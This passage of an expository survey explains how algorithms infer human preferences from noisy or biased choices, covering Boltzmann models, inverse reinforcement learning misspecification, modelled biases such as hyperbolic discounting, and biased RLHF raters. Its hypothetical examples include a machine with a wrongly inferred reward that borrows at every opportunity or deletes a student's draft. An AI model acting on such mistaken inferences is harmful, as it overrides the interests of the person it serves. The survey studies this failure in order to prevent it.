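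*Risky decision making*, a later paper on testing for such violations, also judged the earlier evidence indecisive, because mixtures of consistent preferences, with or without response errors, could produce it. The economists David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reached a different conclusion from experiments with gambles that work like a trick set of dice, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. They concluded, in a passage quoted in *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, that the cycles "reflect latent intransitive preference rather than noisy implementation of transitive preferences". Someone who always takes the gamble that will probably pay more has a definite reason to choose in a cycle, and would keep doing so however many times the experimenter asked.

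Choices can become less stable without becoming cyclical. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports on people with damage to a part of the brain involved in judging what things are worth. They were shown five items in pairs and chose 15 times between each pair. Their preferences were unstable but still compatible with a mixture of consistent rankings.

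The reanalysis by Regenwetter and colleagues supports the idea that people rank things consistently, but it gives less support to the algorithms in the previous section, which look for a single utility function. A Boltzmann model fitted to the adviser's choices would assign all three places the same utility. But the adviser has a clear favourite each day, so an assistant that booked a place at random would be wrong two times out of three. Including the day in the description of the choice removes the randomness in this example. Some of what looks like noise is probably due to a missing variable of this kind.

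### Imprecise thinking and deliberate variety

Choices between gambles have no correct answer, so it is hard to say how much of the inconsistency in them is error. Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016) used a task that does have one. People saw a series of striped patches and had to combine clues from their tilts to find the right response. The standard was an ideal observer, a model that weighs every clue perfectly. *Noise in Cognition*, a review, describes a study of this design that considered three possible sources of noise: seeing each patch, combining the evidence, and choosing the response. The researchers could separate them by varying the number of clues and possible responses, because noise in combining the evidence builds up with every extra clue, while noise in the response enters only once. Almost all the departures from the ideal came from combining the evidence.

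That step can go wrong because people apply a good rule imprecisely, or because they apply a bad rule, such as giving the last few patches too much weight. Showing the same series twice helps distinguish the two, since a bad rule tends to give the same wrong answer both times, while imprecision often gives different ones. Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the shortfall at this step to imprecision and the rest to systematic departures from the ideal, which is a large share for a task with no temptation, delay or misleading wording.

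*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing every candidate rule both with and without imprecision, because researchers who compare only the rules can mistake a good rule carried out imprecisely for a bad one. Even this may not cleanly separate the effects of the rule from those of imprecision. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, asked people to judge the average tilt of an array of striped patches. They tested the idea that people allow for noise in what they see but are blind to the noise in their own averaging. Someone unaware of that noise will trust their average too much every time, instead of leaning more on what they already knew, so random noise can cause a systematic error.

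Other people vary their choices on purpose. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, most of those who changed their answers said they had done so deliberately. They did so mainly when neither option was clearly better, and some paid a small fee to let a coin decide. Assuming Boltzmann choice would misrepresent such people's preferences. If someone split ten evenings equally between two restaurants because they like variety, the algorithm would infer that they are indifferent between the two. A machine using this result would rate ten evenings at the same restaurant as highly as an even split.

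The random share of human inconsistency depends on the kind of choice. Randomness seems to account for most of the inconsistency in quick judgements about ambiguous evidence. It may also account for most reversals between similar gambles, though that randomness could well be in what people want rather than in how accurately they choose. When a choice involves delay, rare dangers or a persuasive label, people tend to err in a known direction, and the evidence from quick judgements and gambles gives no reason to call those errors random.

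### Simulated people with known biases

To find out what happens when an algorithm treats a bias as noise, researchers need to know the person's true utilities, and with real people they don't. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max(a) Σ(s′) P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

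The planner considers each action a and the states s′ that might follow it. For each of these it adds the immediate reward to the value of being in the new state, shrunk by the discount factor γ because it comes a step later. It averages over the possible new states and takes the best action. Chan and colleagues created each bias by altering one part of the equation:

| Bias | Part altered | How the simulated person plans |
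|---|---|---|
| Noise | The maximum | Boltzmann choice replaces picking the best action |
| Illusion of control | Probabilities | Raises each to the power n and rescales them to add up to one |
| Optimism or pessimism | Probabilities | Inflates those of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Loss aversion | Rewards | Takes logarithms of gains and losses, then multiplies losses by c |
| Fixation on peaks | The sum | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
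| Myopia | Discounting | Uses a lower γ, or looks only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

For example, if an action goes wrong 20 percent of the time, a person with n = 2 plans as though it went wrong only 6 percent of the time.

In their main test, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and 64 possible reward functions. The algorithm observed up to 30 actions in a row and updated the probability of each reward function. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and giving all 64 the same probability scores ln 64, or about 4.2. If the algorithm scores worse than it did at the start, the observations have made its estimate worse.

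When the algorithm assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10 and the person was biased in some other way, its inferences were much less accurate, and sometimes worse than the prior. In one example, a myopic person on a grid walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to take into account. The algorithm assumes that the person can see both, so it concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller. Suppose it starts with even odds between the rewards being similar and the distant one being much larger, and each step the person takes is nine times more likely if the rewards are similar. Three steps then multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, leaving the truth with a probability of about 0.1 percent. More steps in the same direction would lower it further.

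If the algorithm models the bias correctly, however, a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. Assigning equal probability to all four gives a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. After observing a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the algorithm scored 1.383. It had learned almost nothing, because this driver merged in much the same way under every reward function. With a driver who planned only three steps ahead, it scored 0.690, about the same as narrowing the four possibilities to two. This driver made the poor decision to overtake by going off the road if their reward function gave enough weight to speed, and otherwise merged normally, so the algorithm could infer from the mistake that the driver valued speed.

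Behaviour reveals a person's wants only to the extent that different wants would lead to different behaviour. Noise helps reveal them because the rate of mistakes shows how strong a preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a person who follows Boltzmann choice reveals everything about the reward, while a perfectly rational person reveals nothing. With enough data, every bias they tried except loss aversion also made the reward easier to infer at some strength.

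The algorithm needs the right model to benefit from this, but the model doesn't have to be exact to beat Boltzmann choice. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough, even when the algorithm was wrong about its strength. Even confusing the two forms of myopia, a low γ and a short planning horizon, was better than assuming noise. These results come from simulations in which each person had one bias. Real people probably have several at once, including some that nobody has described yet.

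### Can a lower β absorb a bias?

A simpler remedy is to keep Boltzmann choice and lower β, so that the algorithm gives less weight to a biased person's choices. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this on simulated people who had to cross a grid of coloured cells. They first gave each person four different reward functions to follow and found the β that best explained the responses. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses. They measured success by regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred function instead of the true one.

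Fitting β gave less regret than the common default of β = 1 for people who were myopic or fixated on peaks, but made hardly any difference for optimists and pessimists. The fitted β often still gave much more regret than an algorithm that was given the actual bias.

The method fails for optimists partly because their best β varies from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on some tasks doesn't carry over to others. With extreme optimism or pessimism, Boltzmann choice could not reproduce the behaviour under any of the sampled reward functions. The failure is harder to notice with severe myopia. There the fitted β was stable and the model matched the behaviour almost perfectly, yet the algorithm still did worse than one that was given the bias. Someone who hardly looks beyond the next step behaves much the same whatever lies further off, so almost every reward function fitted equally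 well and, as with the commuter's bus, a good fit was no evidence that the utilities were right.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low, so they recommend a low value when in doubt. If a mistake lowers the person's reward by L, its probability under the true reward function is at most exp(−βL). For L = 1, this limit is 37 percent when β = 1 but less than 0.005 percent when β = 10. An algorithm that overestimates the person's reliability can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistake. If it underestimates the reliability of a person who never makes mistakes, the true reward function still fits the choices as well as any other, and the algorithm is only less certain than it could be.

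The experimenters then tried the method on seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, using slippery controls that made the demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from the demonstrations but made no difference to the comparisons, which people answered nearly perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm could choose which kind of question to ask, because with a realistic β the algorithm relied on comparisons when demonstrations were unreliable. With seven people, these results are only suggestive. The participants were also pursuing assigned goals, and nobody can calibrate β this way on goals that only the person knows.

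### Very cautious people who look only fairly cautious

Even when a person's inconsistency is random, assuming the wrong kind of randomness can bias the estimate. For example, Apesteguia and Ballester found that a more risk-averse person can seem more likely to gamble. In the earlier choice between a sure £40 and a coin toss for £100 or £10, again with β = 10, the predicted chance of taking the £40 rises with the risk-aversion parameter r to a peak of about 92 percent near r = 0.92, then falls back towards 50 percent.

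If someone takes the sure £40 every time, the analyst will estimate r at 0.92, which is the closest fit, although no value of r predicts this behaviour. If the person's real r is 3, the analyst will mistake an extremely cautious person for a fairly cautious one. The error matters in the next decision, because the coin toss is worth as much as a sure £33 to someone with r = 0.92 but only £14 to someone with r = 3. A machine that relied on the estimate would turn down a sure £20 in favour of the toss, even though the person would prefer the £20.

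The analyst could raise β, which would attribute the perfect record to greater reliability. But if the person makes mistakes in other choices, a higher β will fit those badly. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the peak comes from the formula. If the analyst instead lets r vary at random from choice to choice, any set of values above about 0.64 can explain the perfect record. One pair of options can't determine how far above 0.64 the values lie, but this model doesn't bias the estimate towards the wrong answer, and choices involving smaller sure amounts would narrow the range.

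### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human choice will ever be exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred utilities. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that it can cause a huge one. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any set of observed actions there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the estimate. This person is irrationally fond of tiny ranges around the observed actions. The ranges are so narrow that they hardly change the person's overall behaviour, but they contain all the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and it is hard to imagine a driver who is drawn to turning the wheel by 10 degrees but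 not by 10.01.

For less contrived people they prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c measures how sharply the evidence picks out one reward. Under this bound, a better model of the person guarantees a smaller maximum error.

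The result requires log-concavity, which roughly means that an action can't become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. This condition fails even in some simple problems. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing the person go up is therefore evidence for both ranges, and a small error in the model may move the estimate from one to the other.

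The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence when the model gets the person's discount factor wrong. One of their test problems has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's real factor were 0.97, the formula would limit the divergence to 500. But the unknown reward in that problem lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error can't exceed 9 anyway, and the bound is useful only if c is over 100.

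Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. In the first, simulated people crossed grids containing lava, a safe stopping place worth 1 and a goal worth 3. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the people became more myopic or more overconfident about their control. Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and had the algorithm infer where the pad was. Players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As Hong and colleagues blended more of this real behaviour into the assumed model, the estimated location improved steadily, with no sudden jumps. However, they pooled the ten players into one average player, and the algorithm had to infer only a single number.

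They also simulated people who were still learning to play, each fixed at one stage of learning, and again found that smaller departures from the model meant smaller errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most work on imperfect demonstrators assumes their behaviour stays fixed, and instead studies how to infer rewards from someone who is improving. Such a person's early mistakes are neither a fixed bias nor constant noise.

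### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which mistakes in the model are harmless when data are unlimited. The answer depends on what the learned reward is for. If the aim is only to find the best policy in the situation where the person was observed, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice succeeds if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other. The noise doesn't need to follow the Boltzmann formula. Someone who makes random mistakes 10 percent of the time meets this condition, and so does someone whose mistakes have a pattern, as long as the best action remains the most common.

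The biased commuter fails this condition. If the bus has a utility of 0.65, cycling is better whenever the chance of rain is below 35 percent, but the commuter thinks rain is more likely than forecast and switches to the bus at 25 percent. When the forecast is between 25 and 35 percent, the commuter usually makes the worse choice, and a machine that learned from these choices would too. A person who books a gym class but stays home most Fridays fails the condition in the same way, if they truly want to go.

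A more demanding aim is to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones. A machine needs this ranking if it can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others. For this aim, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, which just rescales the rewards. Maximum entropy models tolerate only the equivalent error in their own noise parameter. Models that assume perfect choice tolerate no error for either aim.

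None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong beliefs about what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate expected a slight error in either to do only slight damage, but they had considered only whether two reward functions were equivalent, not how far apart they were. In 2024 they measured that distance, defining it as zero when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and found that the damage can be large no matter how small the error is (*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate, 2024).

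Suppose, for example, that a person can take a loan that gives 900 points now and takes away 1,000 points one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain and the loss cancel out, so the person ignores the loan and decides based on other things, worth a point or two each. An analyst who thinks the factor is 0.91 might infer from this indifference that the repayment takes away only 989 points. If a machine uses a reward function with this smaller loss and the person's real discount factor, each loan will appear to gain almost 10 points, so the machine will borrow at every opportunity and neglect the things the person cared about. With a larger loan, an even smaller error in the discount factor would cause the same problem.

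Skalse and Abate also proved that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can lead to a very different inferred reward. This is clearest when a person barely cares which option they get. If they pick A 50.1 percent of the time, a drop to 49.9 percent reverses the inferred preference.

These conclusions look much more pessimistic than those of Hong and colleagues, whose work Skalse and Abate criticise directly. Hong and colleagues measured error as the ordinary distance between reward parameters, but two reward functions with tiny values can be close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They also assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and left open how often log-concavity holds.

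Most of the disagreement, though, comes from which reward functions each side allows. Hong and colleagues searched for one number within a limited range, such as the position of a landing pad, which limits how wrong the answer can be. Skalse and Abate allowed every possible reward function, including ones with huge gains and losses that happen to cancel out. They acknowledge that ruling out such functions in advance might avoid some of the trouble, provided the true reward function isn't one of them. An algorithm with a few well-chosen unknowns is therefore likely to cope with a slightly wrong model of human choice, while one that learns a reward from scratch with a large neural network has less protection.

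Even with a correct model, a learned reward may be right for the situation in which the algorithm observed the person and wrong once actions have different consequences, because reward functions that agree in the first situation can disagree in the second. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by choosing the situations in which to observe the person, who may be slightly mistaken about their objective. As the data grow, the learned reward does about as well in new situations as the reward the person was actually following. The person's own mistake remains: "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." That may be acceptable for a machine meant to drive as well as its owner, but it isn't enough for one meant to predict what the owner would have done without the mistake.

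## How can an algorithm model systematic errors?

An algorithm can correct for a systematic error if its model of the person includes that error. The designer replaces "picks the best option, apart from chance slips" with a fuller account of how the person decides, such as a tendency to overestimate danger, and leaves the strength of the tendency as an unknown number. The algorithm then estimates this number together with the utilities:

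P(utilities, bias | choices) ∝ P(choices | utilities, bias) × P(utilities, bias)

The first term on the right is the account of how the person decides, and the second is the prior.

The commuter thinks rain is more likely than the forecast says, by an amount b, and gets utility u from taking the bus. If the commuter switches from cycling to the bus when the forecast reaches 25 percent, then 1 − (0.25 + b) = u, so u and b add up to 0.75. An algorithm that ignores the bias sets b to zero and overestimates u. Even if it includes the bias, it learns only the sum from this choice, and needs another choice that depends on b alone. Suppose the commuter can bet on rain or on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 30 percent of the balls are red, with the same prize for either, and finds the two bets equally attractive when the forecast is 20 percent. The commuter must then think the chance of rain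 is 30 percent, so b is 0.1 and u is 0.65.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such a model for people who are impatient, misinformed or both. They kept Boltzmann choice for the random part of behaviour and added hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the utility of an outcome at delay d by

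1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so from a distance the same person prefers to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

A naive planner expects to rank the options later as they rank them now, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts that their ranking will change. In the algorithm, both value an action by predicting their own next choice, and they differ only in the delay they use for that prediction. The naive planner uses the delay already built up (d + 1), while the sophisticated planner resets it to zero because they will judge the next choice from the moment they make it.

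In the main scenario, Alice and Beth are looking for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. The following numbers are only an illustration. A doughnut has utility 6, the café has utility 11, and k is 1 per minute. One doughnut shop is four minutes away. The direct route to the café takes seven minutes and passes close to the other doughnut shop. A longer route that avoids that shop takes eight minutes.

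| Option | Value at the start | Value after four minutes on the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 6/5 = 1.20 | – |
| Doughnut shop on the way | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/2 = 3.00 |
| Café, direct route | 11/8 = 1.38 | 11/4 = 2.75 |
| Café, longer route | 11/9 = 1.22 | – |

Alice is naive. She takes the direct route to the café, comes within a minute of a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the nearer shop. Beth is sophisticated and knows that she would give in on the direct route, so she takes the longer one. If the direct route were the only one, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, since she expects to end up with a doughnut anyway.

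An observer can infer Alice's preferences from her walk. If a doughnut has utility 6 and k is 1, she would set off for the café only if the café's utility were above 9.6, and would stop for the doughnut on the way only if the café's utility were below 12. So she prefers the café, though not by much. If k is 0.5, the range shrinks to between 9 and 10. If k is zero, no utility explains her walk unless her choices are very noisy.

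Evans and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate all these unknowns together: the utilities, k, the amount of noise, whether the person discounts and, if so, is naive or sophisticated, and what the person believes about which places are open. They gave every value within set limits the same prior probability, divided the ranges into a grid, and calculated the probability of the observed walk under each combination of values.

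False beliefs change what an algorithm can infer from a walk. Suppose Beth's longer route also leads past a noodle shop that is closed today. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she probably thought the shop was open, but not if she knew it was closed. An algorithm that doesn't know what she believed has to keep both explanations, along with the one about temptation.

In another test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, when they took the long way round. The algorithm assigned a 59 percent probability to the person preferring the café, because the detour is hard to explain otherwise. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

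Evans and colleagues then showed people similar scenarios. A group of 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for both Alice's walk and Beth's. Another 71 people, without that background, wrote their own explanations, and more often mentioned a false belief or a simple preference for one branch over the other. The algorithm's three most likely explanations were the same as theirs. When 50 people saw the three lunches, 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split, but people clearly weren't just counting visits.

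Agreement with human judges shows that the algorithm reasons about temptation roughly as people do, but not that the inferred preferences are right, because the walkers were imaginary and had no preferences to check against. If people tend to see temptation where there is only a change of mind, the algorithm will agree with them by making the same mistake. Evans and colleagues listed a better standard for evaluation as a priority for later work.

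Other researchers have since used the same approach to model other errors. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate what a person pays attention to. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist may not have noticed the cyclist, but an algorithm that assumes full attention would infer that the driver doesn't care. They tested their method on simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to language models playing repeated games, estimating their discounting, short-sighted planning, lapses and tendency to repeat the last move.

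### Learning the bias from examples

A designer who builds the wrong bias into an algorithm can cause harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. An algorithm that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a machine that acted on this could delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

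They therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They treated the person as a planner, a procedure that takes a situation and a set of rewards and produces a policy, and trained a neural network to imitate it. They used a value iteration network, whose layers mimic the steps of planning. Each step updates the value of every square on a map from the values of its neighbours, as in the Bellman equation, but the network learns the details of the update from examples. Training can adjust either the network, with the rewards fixed, or the rewards, with the network fixed, until the network's moves match the person's.

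This can't work without some assumption about the person, because a planner who seeks rewards and one who avoids them behave identically if the rewards have opposite signs. Shah and colleagues always assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns how the person plans from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the algorithm then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.
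- **The person is close to optimal.** The network starts by learning to imitate 7,000 simulated perfect planners. The algorithm then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the person.

They tested both versions on simulated people moving around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. One was a perfect planner and five had a bias: naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, myopia, overconfidence or underconfidence. Each also had a noisy twin who followed Boltzmann choice. A machine then planned with the inferred rewards, and its score was the share of the maximum true reward that it earned. Averaged over the six people in each group, the scores were:

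| Model of the person | People without noise | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes perfect choice | 87% | 47% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
| Neural planner, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Neural planner, learned by assuming near-optimality | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect choice | 96% | 48% |

Learning the bias did well in both groups, while each fixed assumption failed badly in at least one. But for people without noise, it did no better than assuming that they were perfect. An exact planner scored nine points higher, even though it also assumed that they were perfect, which was false for five of the six. The neural network's calculations are approximate, and those errors lowered the score more than the biases did. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a bias was too small to make up for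 this loss, and recommended a middle way between flexible learning and using known facts about human biases.

Their own figures for noisy people make that conclusion look too strong. The exact planner did much worse than the learned ones in that case, though a fairer comparison would have included an exact planner designed for noisy choices. The scoring also makes methods that ignore bias look better than they are, because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square has revealed where it is, and a method can score well with little other information.

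When Shah and colleagues dropped the head start from perfect planners, the inferred rewards earned less than 3 percent of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting moves on rearranged grids. It predicted 72 percent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version with the head start. The network had learned a combination of planner and rewards that matched the behaviour, even though the rewards were wrong.

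### Taking the long way to work every day

An algorithm can account for people repeating their mistakes without describing a particular bias. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the rewards are known, a Boltzmann choice model gives route A the same probability on the fifth day as on the first, because it treats each day's choice as independent.

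Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The person in effect draws a policy once and sticks to it, so each observed action is evidence about the next one. Suppose route A has a prior probability of 20 percent, and this prior has the same weight as one day of observation. If the person takes route A for four days, the probability that they take it on the fifth is (0.2 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 84 percent.

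Because there are too many policies to list, Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the situation and a few random numbers as input. Each set of numbers produces a different policy, and the training favours policies that earn high rewards and differ from one another. In a small world where an agent carries apples around an obstacle, one number came to control which side of the obstacle the agent passed on the way to the tree, and another controlled the way back. After watching a few moves, the algorithm could work out which numbers fitted the agent.

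They also tested the method on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare soup together. It predicted people's actions far better than ordinary Boltzmann choice, and about as well as a model that had learned to imitate people from much more data. The method adapted to each player within an episode of less than three minutes.

Laidlaw and Dragan took the rewards as known, but the same idea would change what an algorithm infers about utilities. If route B is best and each day is a separate draw, four days on route A have a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, so the algorithm will quickly infer that the person prefers route A. If the person instead sticks to one policy, the probability is about 7 percent under the simple prior above. Even a thousand days on route A would have a probability of 0.09 percent, which makes them about as informative as four or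 five independent choices. The algorithm still can't tell a habit from a preference, but it now treats repetition as weaker evidence of a preference.

### Caution about money

Some departures from the standard model aren't mistakes at all. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people maximise their average total reward, so someone who turns down a gamble with good odds looks irrational, or seems to want something other than money. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, take the money as given and learn the person's attitude to risk. They assume that the person chooses the policy that maximises

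the average of U(total winnings)

where U is an unknown rising curve. If each extra euro adds less to U than the one before, the person is cautious.

Past winnings can affect later choices. Someone offered either €50 for certain or a gamble between €150 and nothing might gamble if they have already won €1,000, but take the €50 if they have won nothing so far. Under a model in which choices depend only on the current state, these choices would look inconsistent.

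Fifteen lab members told Lazzati and Metelli how they would play a game of five moves on four levels. Staying put paid €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. A greedy move paid double but carried a one-in-five risk of falling a level. Trying to climb a level paid nothing and succeeded one time in three. Ten of the fifteen gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. Some of this could be carelessness, because the model doesn't allow for random errors, so a careless answer would look like a change in attitude.

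To see which curve fitted best, Lazzati and Metelli calculated how far each person's play fell short of the best possible play under each curve. The average shortfall was 28 percent if people care only about average winnings, 13 percent if U is the square root of winnings, and 45 percent for a risk-seeking curve. They had also asked the participants about one-off gambles and used the answers to draw a curve for each person. These personal curves left a shortfall of 22 percent, so a single square-root curve for everybody described their play better than curves based on their own answers. People may struggle to apply their attitude to single gambles across a series of decisions, or the square root may happen to suit this game.

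For two participants, all the curves fitted almost perfectly, so their play showed almost nothing about their attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two curves that explain the same behaviour can lead to completely different policies in a new situation. Watching the person in several situations rules out some curves, and seeing perfect choices in every possible situation would leave only one. Learning the rewards and the attitude to risk together is harder, and remains an open problem.

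### People who are still finding out what they like

A new subscriber to a film service may watch a documentary, a comedy and a horror film before settling on thrillers. These early mistakes fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can learn about such a person's preferences under two assumptions about how their choices improve.

The weaker assumption is that the person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best option by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this strategy loses at most one unit more in total than the person does. But the observer can't recover the utilities of the other options. Someone who always watches thrillers would satisfy the assumption whether they found everything else unbearable or liked all genres equally.

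The stronger assumption is that the person follows Boltzmann choice throughout, using estimates of their own utilities that gradually become accurate. The observer can then calculate utilities from how often the person picks each option, as with the nine choices out of ten. The person's early experiments distort these counts, but their effect shrinks as more choices are observed. The paper proves that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the person's error does.

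The guarantee holds only if the noise follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β. It covers only errors that disappear with experience, so it does not apply to someone who keeps giving in to doughnuts.

### Raters with biases and false beliefs

Developers who train language models on human comparisons can't easily write a planning model for every annotator. Horter and colleagues suggest a simpler correction, which is to lower β for each comparison that looks biased. They ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a bias, and then set

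β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the point at which distrust sets in and k is how sharply it does. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a comparison with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02, which leaves it almost no influence on the reward model.

The main test used about 30,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. Simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these labels with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.7 percent of the time, down from 42.4 percent before training. Lowering the fixed β didn't help, because it weakened the good labels as much as the bad ones. With a separate β for each comparison, the model gave the correct answer 67.6 percent of the time.

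The improvement depended almost entirely on how well the judging model recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised with more than 85 percent accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points. For four biases it could barely recognise, the share rose by at most one point. Three-quarters of the labels were wrong, so the method worked by letting the judging model overrule most of the annotators. This is reasonable for the Linda puzzle, which has a correct answer, but much less so for a question of taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-established experiments show that people reason badly.

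Annotators can also have false beliefs about the system they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider an annotator who compares two videos of a self-driving car, one where it takes a short road along a cliff and one where it takes a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that never makes mistakes and worse for one that sometimes swerves, so the rating depends on how well the annotator expects the car to drive.

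An algorithm can model a rater's mistaken beliefs about how a car will behave by replacing the reward in the Boltzmann formula with the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than what the car would normally do. The rater calculates the advantage from how they imagine the car will behave in the future. If they imagine this wrongly, they can recommend the cliff road to a car that will fall off it, even if their goals are sensible.

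Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a grid with cliffs, varying how often the trained agent moved at random. An agent that never moved at random earned an average of 7.9 if the rater knew this, but 3.5 if the rater thought half its moves were random. When half the moves really were random, the agent scored −7.4 with a rater who knew this and −8.5 with a rater who expected perfection. But when 10 percent of the moves were random, the rater who expected perfection produced a better agent than the rater who knew the true rate.

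They then tested whether real raters think this way. Before rating 15 pairs of driving videos, some people watched the car drive safely and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen the crash were more likely to prefer cautious driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video beforehand. The analysis also used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

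Raters were randomly assigned to videos, so the groups presumably had similar wishes. An algorithm that treats the ratings as pure utilities would still infer that one group cared more about safety. Dandekar and colleagues recommend fixing this before the algorithm receives any data, by showing raters a representative sample of what the current system does.

### Errors that nobody listed

These methods correct only the errors that their designers listed or could learn from extra data. The lunch model, for example, has no term for variety, though variety was one of the explanations that people rated. If Alice wanted a change, the algorithm has to attribute her doughnut to temptation, a false belief, a taste for that branch or noise. Adding variety would help with Alice, but each new bias is another unknown, so more combinations of biases and utilities would fit the same choices. Chan and colleagues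 found that a roughly correct model of a bias often works better than assuming the errors are noise, but someone must first suspect the right kind of bias.

Even with more data, an observer can also fail to identify which error a person is making. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study someone who chooses repeatedly between slot machines while an observer sees the choices but not the payouts. Suppose a machine pays out half the time and the player mistakes one loss in five for a win. To the player, it seems to pay out 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60 percent of the time. The player therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased person at a machine that really pays out 60 percent, and the observer can only guess which of the two they are watching, however long they watch.

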